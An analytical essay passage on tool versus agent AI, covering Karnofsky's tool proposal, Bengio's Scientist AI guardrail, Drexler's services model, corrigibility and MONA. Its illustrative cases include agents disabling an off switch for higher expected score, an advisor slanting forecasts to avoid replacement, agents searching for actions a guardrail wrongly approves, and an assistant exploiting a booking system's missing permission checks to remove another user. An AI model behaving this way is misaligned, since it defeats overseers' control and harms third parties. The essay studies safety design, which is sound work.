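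Bostrom objects that a strong enough search can itself produce a harmful plan that nobody asked for, simply because the plan meets the stated criteria. In *Superintelligence* he describes an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program had no goal involving radios, but its solution turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had thought to forbid.

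A person who reads the resulting plan can reject it, but this doesn't help if the software causes harm while still looking for an answer, as in Bostrom's other example, where it begins by getting more computers. Tallinn similarly asked Karnofsky what would stop a tool from doing damage while it worked on a very hard question, such as the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP.

Karnofsky answered that considering several actions requires estimating their consequences without carrying them out. People do this all the time, and a computer can evaluate a complicated formula without interfering in the world. This is a good answer for a program that runs fixed steps on fixed hardware, but a weaker one for a system that can plan its own research, write programs and connect to other machines. Yudkowsky's point about the Rubik's Cube suggests that a superhuman tool might have to be such a system.

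### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

Karnofsky also replied to three common arguments that general AI would have to be an agent, or that people would make it one.

The first argument is that general AI will arise when a program rewrites its own code, and that the result will be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He wrote that self-improving software had not led to many "explosions" so far, and that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Software clever enough to improve itself would probably already be an extremely useful tool, so its owner would have less need to risk letting it do so.

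Karnofsky gave Tallinn a further reason. A program can teach itself chess because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn general intelligence by trial and error. Otherwise, its makers would have to understand general intelligence well enough to recognise an improvement, and with that understanding they could build the tool directly. Language models have since gained broad abilities by learning to predict text, without a perfect simulation or an agreed theory of intelligence. Karnofsky overlooked this possibility, but it supports his main claim, because the models gained those abilities without rewriting themselves.

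Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a superhuman tool without self-improvement. He said that doing so would remove only one part of the problem. Tallinn thought that developers would naturally use early versions of an AI to help build later ones, as programmers already use a compiler to compile its own source code. Karnofsky agreed, but expected developers to ask the AI for suggestions and consider each one rather than let it act on its own.

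The next objection is that predicting well requires data, and collecting data is something agents do. Karnofsky's tool treats its data set as fixed. It might have a few safe ways of getting more, such as sending queries to a Google service, but otherwise it would tell people what it needed and why. As it proved reliable in a particular area, people could drop some of the checks. Dropping them is sensible, but it could gradually turn the tool into an agent. One commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post asked how anyone would prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

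The last objection is that people will build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals do. Karnofsky thought programmers that reckless would ignore any theory of friendliness, so the world would instead need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

In the correspondence with Tallinn, though, he called his program "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve the aims of anyone who used it, good or bad. He thought it would be safe if its user had good intentions and accepted checks from other people. He also agreed that it would probably be easy to turn the program into an agent by adding a loop that queried it and acted on the answers. Tallinn imagined a loop that repeatedly queried the program for which messages to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

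At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn thought the probability that all three were true was less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

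Requiring all three to hold lowers the total probability considerably. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 73%. For a total of 99%, each would need about 99.7%. Giving each about 46% produces Tallinn's upper figure of 10%. He could therefore have thought it fairly likely that the first general AI would be a tool, so his numbers shouldn't be read as the probability of that.

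### Tools as the default

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A computer reallocates memory without asking its user. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and corrects a skid without consulting the driver, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to show him how to move. People mostly notice the software that talks to them, which is a small part of the total. Yudkowsky argued that in most cases human advice takes too much time and effort to get, or adds too little. Gwern's economic argument rests on the same point.

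This is consistent with Karnofsky's claim that almost any program *can* run as a tool. Engineers could make a car's stability control display advice instead of acting, but the car would leave the road before the driver could read it. But it shows that his forecast doesn't follow from that claim. Separable steps allow people to build a tool, and whether they do depends on how much they lose by waiting for someone to act.

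Yudkowsky lists computer scientists and science-fiction writers who also hadn't thought of making advanced AI a tool, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Isaac Asimov. A commenter replied that two prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did expect tools. Yudkowsky's list is a fair defence against the charge that the institute had neglected something obvious, but it is weak evidence about what people will eventually build.

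Yudkowsky also argued that the two designs need the same specialists. A researcher who studies how an agent might misunderstand people would be useful to a team building a tool, because both systems need a model of the world and have to identify the user within it. Luke Muehlhauser, who contributed to the reply, argued separately that understanding tools was part of a friendly-AI researcher's job, and that a self-improving agent was only one of the approaches under consideration.

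This argument was partly about whether donors should support the institute, but it also affects the probabilities. The more problems tools and agents share, the closer P(friendly | tool) should be to P(friendly | agent). If researchers can't make a machine understand what a town wants, they will have trouble with both tools and agents.

### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls his earlier guess that experts had strong reasons for not worrying about AI, and that the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for one. After meeting more researchers and seeing how they received *Superintelligence*, he decided that no established field had the relevant expertise.

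He gave more detail in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, cited here under Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He had seen no AI researchers using his argument about tools, which made him less sure that it mattered. He considered this weak evidence, because he had also concluded that most researchers hadn't thought about the subject.

His technical reasons are better. He wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. The combination of reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. He had previously thought both unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

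The default picture is therefore the weakest of his 2012 claims, since he gave up much of the reason for it. His claim about separate steps still holds in part, because people can put a person between a system's output and the world even if they don't know how the system works inside. But they can't count on having a readable list of actions and scores, because a neural network needn't contain one.

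His claim that a tool has no reason to deceive holds for a system whose report nobody has selected for its effect on readers. Developers who train a system by rewarding the answers that people like have made exactly that selection, even if the system does nothing but answer. (The Scientist AI proposal tries to avoid this by training only for truth.)

The remaining claim is that tools would be far safer than agents. Being able to refuse a tool's plan adds some safety, and even Armstrong, who was looking for problems, counted it in the tool's favour. But how much it helps depends on whether the people who read the plan can understand it and mean well. It seems reasonable to think that tools are more likely than agents to turn out friendly, but to doubt that the gap is as large as Karnofsky suggested in 2012.

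### The argument from autonomy

Some people would prefer tools even if researchers succeeded in aligning superintelligent agents. They regard that outcome as a kind of catastrophe, because the agents would make the discoveries and inventions, and people would be well looked after but obsolete, with too little control over their own future. These critics would rather have AI that helps people think while people supply the goals. If they are right, only systems that aren't agents should count as friendly, and P(agent | friendly) is zero no matter how many well-behaved agents companies build.

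The argument combines a worry about losing control with a worry about having nothing left to achieve, and tools help more with the first. If a tool recommends a flood wall, the town still decides whether to build it. But a tool that solves every open problem in mathematics would leave mathematicians with as little to discover as an agent that did the same. Perhaps they would still enjoy mathematics, as people still enjoy chess even though programs have beaten the best players for decades. Tools also don't protect everyone's control equally. If only one government has a superhuman tool, its citizens and neighbours may have very little say.

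Agents also differ in how much control they take. A sovereign with an open-ended mandate to improve the world might well leave people with few important decisions. An agent that runs a power grid and accepts correction takes much less control, and people could ask it to leave certain problems to them. So the argument is a serious objection to sovereigns, but it doesn't rule out every superintelligent agent.

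If a friendly AI is one that makes people better off, control over the future is only one part of what makes their lives go well. The claim that no superintelligent agent could be friendly therefore assumes that nothing it provided could make up for the loss of control. A patient with a disease that only an agent could cure in time might think the cure would make up for it.

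## A predictor with no goals of its own: the Scientist AI proposal

In Karnofsky's 2011 program, the hardest part, the function that predicts what an action will lead to, is a single unexplained line. The most developed proposal for that function is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and that a superhuman agent with even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger. They proposed a system that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It could speed up scientific research, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build superintelligence more safely.

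That paper contains no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published the mathematical version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in June and revised it in July. Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

### Labelling what people say

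An ordinary language model learns to predict text, so it will learn to write that the Earth is flat if many people write this in similar contexts. If people in the text beg for their lives, it learns to imitate that too, and Bengio suspects this is partly how AI systems acquire a drive for self-preservation.

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with a label on every item. Most items become "communication acts", which record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. For example, one record might be that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true even though the claim is false. A much smaller set of items is written as plain fact, a form reserved for direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs that somebody has run.

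The factual form also lets people ask about things that nobody has verified. They can ask whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say about it. The two forms differ from the start of training, so the network should learn to distinguish them.

Suppose other evidence puts the odds of a flat Earth at one to a million, and then 20 people say the Earth is flat. If their claims were independent, and each was twice as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, together they would multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, and make a flat Earth as likely as not. But if the 20 people learned the belief from one another, the first claim might still double the odds to about one to 500,000, but the other 19 would add almost nothing, because the group would repeat the belief whatever shape the Earth was.

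Bengio used the same case in an April 2026 interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. No matter how many people say that the Earth is flat, he expects the system to find a better explanation for their claim, which is that they share a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons.

All this depends on the labels. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. The Flat Earth Society's claims are easy to label, but a table of results from a drug trial is harder. If the labelling program enters the table as a measurement and the researchers invented the numbers, the predictor will treat fraudulent data as certain. If the program enters every such table as something that researchers said, the predictor will have few facts outside mathematics and computing to check claims against. Bengio and colleagues expect labelling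 mistakes to be rare, and they recommend checking the data and having the predictor give less confident answers where the labels may be wrong.

### How the predictor reaches an answer

The predictor, written Q(y | x), gives the probability that statement y is true if statement x is true. Its training target is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the set of n labelled records and P_0 is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours simpler explanations. P_n is called the Bayesian posterior. It is what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would believe after starting from the prior and taking account of every record.

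Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends on the evidence and the model, and not on the effects of giving it. This reasoner's answers can be honest in this sense and still be false if the data are poor or the prior is badly chosen.

No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The network can answer directly or use a second model, the explainer, to propose intermediate statements. For example, if a town asks whether its river will flood this spring, the explainer might propose "there is deep snow in the hills". Suppose the network gives this statement a probability of 30%, and puts the chance of a flood at 50% with deep snow and 10% without it. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. The real system would sample several sets of such statements and average the results. It could also show the statements to the town, so that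 people could examine the reasons behind the number.

During training, whenever the data record that somebody claimed something, the explainer must also include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations. The network must then give the claim itself a probability, even in subjects like history, where nearly all the evidence consists of what people have said.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient whose despair made the program's answer come true. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail, and either of two forecasts would be accurate once published. If the system publishes a probability of 90%, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it publishes 2%, they leave their money alone and the bank probably survives.

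The 2025 proposal was to ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the problem, but depositors live in the world where the forecast appears. The 2026 paper treats publishing a number q as an action with effects of its own and looks for a number that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" means that someone brings this about instead of merely observing it. The bank has two such numbers, and the predictor doesn't choose between them. The choice falls to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower predicted harm. Somebody still decides what happens to the bank, but the decision is in code that people can read.

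### Withholding an answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold checks it for harm. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely H is if the scaffold releases the answer and how likely if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α.

Here logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. With α at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, because the logit rises by 0.70. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 50% to 51%, because the logit rises by 0.04. The rule is therefore much stricter about a one-point increase when the disaster is unlikely than when its chance is near 50%. It also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe, which may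 be false if the answer is a flood warning.

The same check can work on a separate agent's actions, which is the first use LawZero plans. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix its target weakness, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. The surrounding code then compares these estimates with limits people have set.

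### Training without a stake in the outcome

The proposal requires training to be "consequence-invariant", which means it must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. For example, training can penalise the predictor for underestimating the chance of a flood, but it can't reward the predictor because a town read the forecast and built a better wall.

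This rules out training a system on how much people like its answers. It also rules out choosing the predictor whose published forecasts prove most accurate. Suppose a company releases two election forecasters, planning to keep whichever is more accurate. One gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning. The other gives her 95%, so her rival's donors give up and she wins easily. The company keeps the second forecaster. If it repeats this contest for years, it will select forecasters that make their own forecasts come true, even though it wanted only accuracy.

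Bengio and colleagues avoid this by fixing the data before training and using only those data to choose between versions of the predictor. Events after release can be added to the data for a later predictor, but the current one gets no reward for them.

Proponents expect this training to prevent goals from forming because reliably reaching a difficult target requires feedback. A blindfolded archer won't keep hitting a distant target unless somebody tells her where her arrows land. Reinforcement learning gives a system that kind of feedback on its effects on the world, but this training doesn't. The labels are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals in the other way, by imitating people who have them. With the labels, the predictor has to explain a plea for mercy as something a person said, rather than continue it.

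The paper also states the idea as a symmetry. If two futures looked equally likely beforehand, exchanging them should make no difference to how training treats a predictor. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because it would also have to steer the marker to −5 in the mirror image. But it could steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry blocks many goals but not all. The requirement applies to the training process, not the finished predictor, which will make lopsided errors. The paper says the symmetry is hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour.

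### The safety bound

Training that never rewards a goal might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit that the designers have set. At every step t of training,

P(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

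The definition of R_shell groups all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

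The proof is short. The overall probability is a weighted average of the fractions in the bands, and none of those fractions exceeds C_bad × R_shell, so the average doesn't either. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are small is harder, because nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training rewards harm. Training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does reward, such as coherent answers.

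Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would need many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

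### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The figure of 10^−20,000 comes almost entirely from assuming that the errors are independent. A network that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one network in a hundred had this flaw, the chance of the whole pattern would be about one in a hundred. The paper calls its calculation illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The paper also acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the harmful errors lay in directions where a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

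Bengio and colleagues could answer that a flaw as broad as this would raise the loss, because they require training to include a reasonable share of questions about harm. That requirement helps less with narrow flaws. If training covers a billion questions about harm, a predictor that is wrong on 10,000 of them is wrong on only 0.001%, and its loss may barely change. The argument then has to rely on such predictors being rare, since the loss won't distinguish them from accurate ones.

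In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio supported the rarity claim by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical random network can do very little harm because it has no useful abilities. But R_shell also covers low-loss bands, where the predictors are as good as a trained one. Random settings almost never produce such a network, so nobody can collect enough of them to count the dangerous ones. Nor can these networks be assumed harmless for lack of ability, since one that can predict how people will respond to a message has much of what it would need to manipulate them.

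Bengio and colleagues consider a related objection, that training might produce a hidden goal-seeking part inside the network. This part could answer honestly except when a lie helped it, so a single mechanism would coordinate all the errors. They reply that the lies would increase the loss unless their explanations were consistent with all the predictor's other statements. This is a reasonable check on reasoning that the explainer puts into words, but they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express. They say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

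Outside critics seem to have published little about the rarity assumption itself. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) mentions unnamed critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice.

Researchers could test the assumption by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the assumption. A search that found none would be encouraging, but dangerous predictors could still be too common for the argument to hold.

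The paper also has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on rarity. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This is close to the 2025 proposal's claim that Scientist AI gets safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. But even the posterior could allow small risks to accumulate. Suppose each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, too little for the guardrail to block any of them. If the effects add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The paper says designers must check for this separately or assume it won't happen.

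The theorem organises the argument well, but it doesn't yet provide a usable probability. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more convincing. Removing a direct reward for influencing the world should make goals less likely to form, even if nobody can say by how much.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only harm that comes from something like a hidden goal in the predictor. It doesn't cover scattered mistakes due to too little data or computing power, data that somebody has chosen in order to steer the predictor towards harm, or several predictors that interact.

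A Scientist AI could also be misused. A dishonest candidate could use its honest predictions to find the lie that would win the most votes. The guardrail might block the answer, but whoever controls the system can remove the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent that loss of control. If he is right, most of the remaining risk from a Scientist AI comes from how its owners might use it.

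The 2026 paper reports no experiments with trained models, and none appear to have been published elsewhere as of October 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adjust existing models whose weights are public so that they behave more like a Scientist AI. The second approach loses the mathematical guarantees, because these models have already learned to imitate people, but it could quickly show whether they become more honest without losing ability.

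These experiments matter for accuracy as well as safety. Nobody yet knows whether a network will distinguish "this is true" from "people say this" in subjects where it has seen almost nothing but claims. The paper suggests asking the same question in both forms and checking whether paraphrasing or translating it changes the answers.

### The planned agent

For most of its short history, Scientist AI has been the leading example of an advanced AI that isn't an agent. In the April interview, however, Bengio said that the step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI. People would ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and also a safety goal, and the system would act on the answers. In symbols, it would look for the action a with the highest value of

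Q(goal achieved and safety goal achieved | context, do(a)).

This closely resembles Karnofsky's program with Tallinn's loop added. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that people used to criticise Scientist AI for being too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio now wants to turn it into one deliberately while keeping the safety guarantees.

Bengio's plan for an agent doesn't completely reverse his earlier position. In April 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) already described non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents. The abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, still presents the design as non-agentic and suggests using it to monitor untrusted agents. The specificity of the plan seems new, as does his acknowledgement that the world is demanding agents. He also said he could have explained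 the earlier idea better.

The plan's main difficulty is that an agent searching for ways to achieve its goal may also find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves one in 10,000 harmful actions. If an agent considers a million harmful actions that would achieve its goal, about 100 will pass. An agent that has learned how the guardrail responds could find such actions much more efficiently.

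Bengio's answer is to train one network to choose actions and predict harm together, so that the part choosing actions doesn't learn to exploit places where the part predicting harm is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the system would reject an action when the harm estimate was too uncertain. This should work better than attaching a guardrail to an agent that somebody else has trained to get past it. But it won't catch cases where the network is confident and wrong, the kind of mistake a search is most likely to turn up. Bengio said that his guarantees don't formally depend on the uncertainty estimates and that similar mathematics will cover the agent, but the July paper's proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

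An agent also needs a better definition of harm than a predictor does, because an agent that looks for the best plan satisfying a safety goal will find the gaps in that goal. Lu and Bengio describe an assistant whose user asked whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system didn't check permissions and removed the person at the front of the queue. A definition of harm as death, injury or the loss of money would have allowed this plan. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say an imperfect definition is enough for their predictor, since only the guardrail uses it. Bengio hopes that a definition in ordinary language will let the predictor consider several meanings of "harm" and refuse when one of them might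 apply. That could have stopped the assistant from removing the person at the front of the queue, but the agent would also refuse many harmless requests.

Bengio still holds that the part of the system that does the thinking will have no goals, but under his new plan this no longer means that the whole system won't be an agent. If the plan succeeds, the friendly system that people use will choose actions and carry them out, so it will be an agent or a hybrid even though its predictor is neither. The predictor alone might still be widely used as an adviser and a guardrail, but Bengio, its best-known advocate, no longer expects that to be enough.

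### Cost and timing

The critics that 80,000 Hours mentions also worry that Scientist AI will come too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero has raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hopes to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Training a model to compete with the best would cost billions, and $35 million is less than 2% of even $2 billion.

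Bengio replies that the method shouldn't be much more expensive than the current one. It uses the same kinds of network and much of the same data, changing only the training objective and how people prepare the data. A company that already has the computers could adopt it without starting again. Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable monitor to an existing agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thinks the monitor can be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. LawZero can't afford to build the agentic version, which would need about as much computing power as the best systems of its day.

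So the plan depends on persuading a large company or a government. Bengio says the leading companies focus on small improvements to their existing methods because a failed experiment could leave them behind their rivals. He hopes that results from small models will change their minds, and that an early guardrail will reduce the danger in the meantime, even if it is too rough to satisfy the conditions of the proof. He expects the engineering to take at least another year or two.

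A delay affects the probabilities even if the design is as safe as Bengio believes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 advanced systems are Scientist AIs without an agent around them, and 18 of those 20 are friendly. If only one in ten of the other 980 systems is friendly, there are 98 friendly systems of other kinds, and the Scientist AIs are about 16% of the friendly total.

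## The case for a mixture of agent and tool

If Bengio's plan works, the part of the system that thinks will have no goals, but the system as a whole will still act. Other people expect or want different mixtures, such as a large collection of narrow services or a single agent that lets people correct it. Language models may already be a mixture, since they can play characters with goals without having one lasting goal themselves. Developers could also reward an agent for each step separately and leave the long-term planning to people. These designs put the goals in different places, so they fail in different ways.

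### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that his collection of specialised services could grow out of the ones people already use, such as translation and image recognition, until it covered nearly every task. A wiki entry on the idea, edited by Sotala (2020), defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An agent can meet this definition. For example, a robot that delivers one parcel and then waits for the next job provides a service, but a robot with a standing order to improve the city's deliveries doesn't.

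Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology. But if its developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would use this knowledge to turn one text into another, and its training would not reward planning beyond that task.

A collection of narrow systems also needs a way to handle tasks that nobody has built a system for. Drexler proposes making development a set of services too. Some systems would interpret a request and suggest designs, while others would build, test and upgrade the product, which wouldn't change itself. For example, self-driving cars can send driving data to a central system that trains a new version of their software, and engineers test that version before any car receives it.

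Some services in this design act, but each has at most a small goal that ends with its task, and people choose the larger goals. The safety comes from the boundaries between services, which let people test each one separately, limit the information it receives, return it to an earlier state, and ask rival systems to look for faults in its proposals.

Drexler says these checks depend on diversity among the reviewers. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous design in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model and all miss the same designs, one in ten gets past. This is a bigger problem now than it seemed in 2019, because many services run on a few large language models.

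The main objection is that a single integrated agent might do better than separate services. Suppose an agent designs a bicycle, builds it and sells it. When customers complain about the brakes, it already knows why it chose them. Separate services would have to pass this information to one another and might lose some of it.

Drexler replies that the agent would need all the same abilities, and that combining them in one system only hides the complexity. One of the services could coordinate the others and give the user a single point of contact, so the collection would feel like one well-behaved assistant. He also defines "comprehensive" services to be as broad as general intelligence, so they include anything an agent could do. This definition settles the question of range, but the collection could still be slower or more expensive than the agent. The breadth of today's language models has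 also weakened the point about complexity.

His argument about incentives is better. Buyers want things like a spacecraft design or a proof, and neither requires a system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended aims. He accepts that competition may push people to let machines control fast decisions in markets and on battlefields, which is where Gwern's argument is strongest. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave people more time to evaluate advice, so he sees little reason to give up control of them. An owner who just wants more money might disagree, because "make me rich" is an open-ended task and supervising it is tedious.

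Drexler thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others prevented it, because so many people want to. Comprehensive services would make this easier, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warned that services might together behave like an agent even if none did so alone. He expected superhuman services to come first and to help people control the agents that followed.

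His later essays develop the same view. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows. *The Resource Frame* argues that AI won't acquire a survival drive by default, because training adjusts a system to do better on its tasks, and its own survival isn't one of them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a longtime reader, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking. Drexler grants that a system can learn survival-oriented behaviour as a pattern. This is a large concession, since a service that has learned the pattern might show it during a task where nobody wants it.

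### Agents that accept correction

A corrigible agent has goals and acts on them itself. Its safety depends on letting people stop or change it, which is hard to combine with having a goal. Suppose an agent scores 100 if it finishes a task and zero if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch.

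Designers could try giving an agent a score for being switched off. If finishing its task scores 100, a shutdown score of 99 would still give it a small reason to disable the switch, and 101 would give it a reason to provoke people into using the switch. At exactly 100 it would have no reason to do either, but also no reason to repair the switch if it broke. The agent needs to keep the switch working because people want to be able to use it, and a score for the task doesn't give it that reason.

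*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* makes the difficulty seem worse. If long tasks require the persistence Soares describes, a corrigible agent will have to persist against every obstacle except the people trying to stop it. It's also hard to say what counts as resisting them. An agent that rushes through all its irreversible steps before the weekly review hasn't interfered with its off switch, but the review will come too late to prevent those steps.

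A corrigible agent differs from a tool, although some people suggest that they are the same thing. Unlike a tool, it can act before a person does, but people can still stop or change whatever it is doing.

A corrigible agent that runs a reservoir could misread a sensor at two in the morning, open the gates and flood a campsite. If an engineer told it to close the gates ten minutes later, it would obey immediately and accept retraining the next day, but its corrigibility would not have prevented the flood. A tool would recommend opening the gates and wait for the engineer to wake up. The delay would save the campsite, but if the sensor were right, the dam might fail.

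Conversely, an advisory program that leaves every action to the town might still resist correction by slanting its forecasts whenever the town considers replacing it. This program isn't a tool if a tool must have no goals, but a buyer who checks only that it can't act would think it was one.

The difference between a corrigible agent and a tool matters less when the work is slow and easy to undo. If people can correct an agent's draft report before anyone reads it, they lose little by letting the agent write without permission. Treating a corrigible agent as a tool is therefore a reasonable approximation for office work but a poor one for running a reservoir. Someone estimating P(agent | friendly) should count corrigible agents as agents, because they act without waiting for permission.

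### Models that play characters

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a doctor's letter as a doctor and a swindler's email as a swindler. Some writers on alignment therefore call such a model a simulator. In their view, the characters it simulates have goals but the model doesn't, much as a novelist can work out a murderer's plan without wanting to kill anyone. The characters act only if a scaffold, the software around the model, carries out what they write.

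Safety then depends on choosing the right character, and it helps that no single goal lasts from one character to the next. This is somewhat reassuring about the model but less so about its characters, because a model playing a swindler could still rob people if a program connected it to a bank account.

Reinforcement learning complicates this view, because it rewards the same kind of success whichever character appears. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, report that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contains debates between different perspectives that question and check one another. These debates increase when reinforcement learning rewards base models only for accurate reasoning, although nobody has trained the models to have them. Evans and colleagues say they showed, by priming and amplifying the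 debates, that they account for the models' advantage on hard problems.

Reinforcement learning seems to leave the model with many voices, as the simulator view would predict, but to give them a common purpose. The essay relies on a few studies and doesn't test whether models keep any goal beyond the problem they are working on. The simulator view probably describes base models well, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning selects the characters to achieve.

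Evans and colleagues expect the most capable systems to be mixtures of people and AI, with rules attached to roles. A court can function whoever the judge is, because the judge's role is well defined, and they want similar institutions for AI. They also describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. It isn't obvious whether the copies are a collection of services or a single agent, but if they have all learned the same unwanted goal, it is more useful to describe them as a single agent.

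### Short horizons with long-sighted approval

An agent that plans far ahead can cheat through a series of steps that each look harmless. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method that removes the reward for this kind of cheating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards,

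r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …,

where γ is at most 1 and can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces this with

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to. The overseer must not base the score on what actually happened after the action.

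The model acts, and the long-term planning comes from the overseer's judgement. Because the overseer gives approval during training, nobody has to approve each action once the agent is in use. This avoids the delay that Gwern's commercial argument relies on. The overseer can also spend a long time deciding on a score, and might even run a prediction market or research project to set it.

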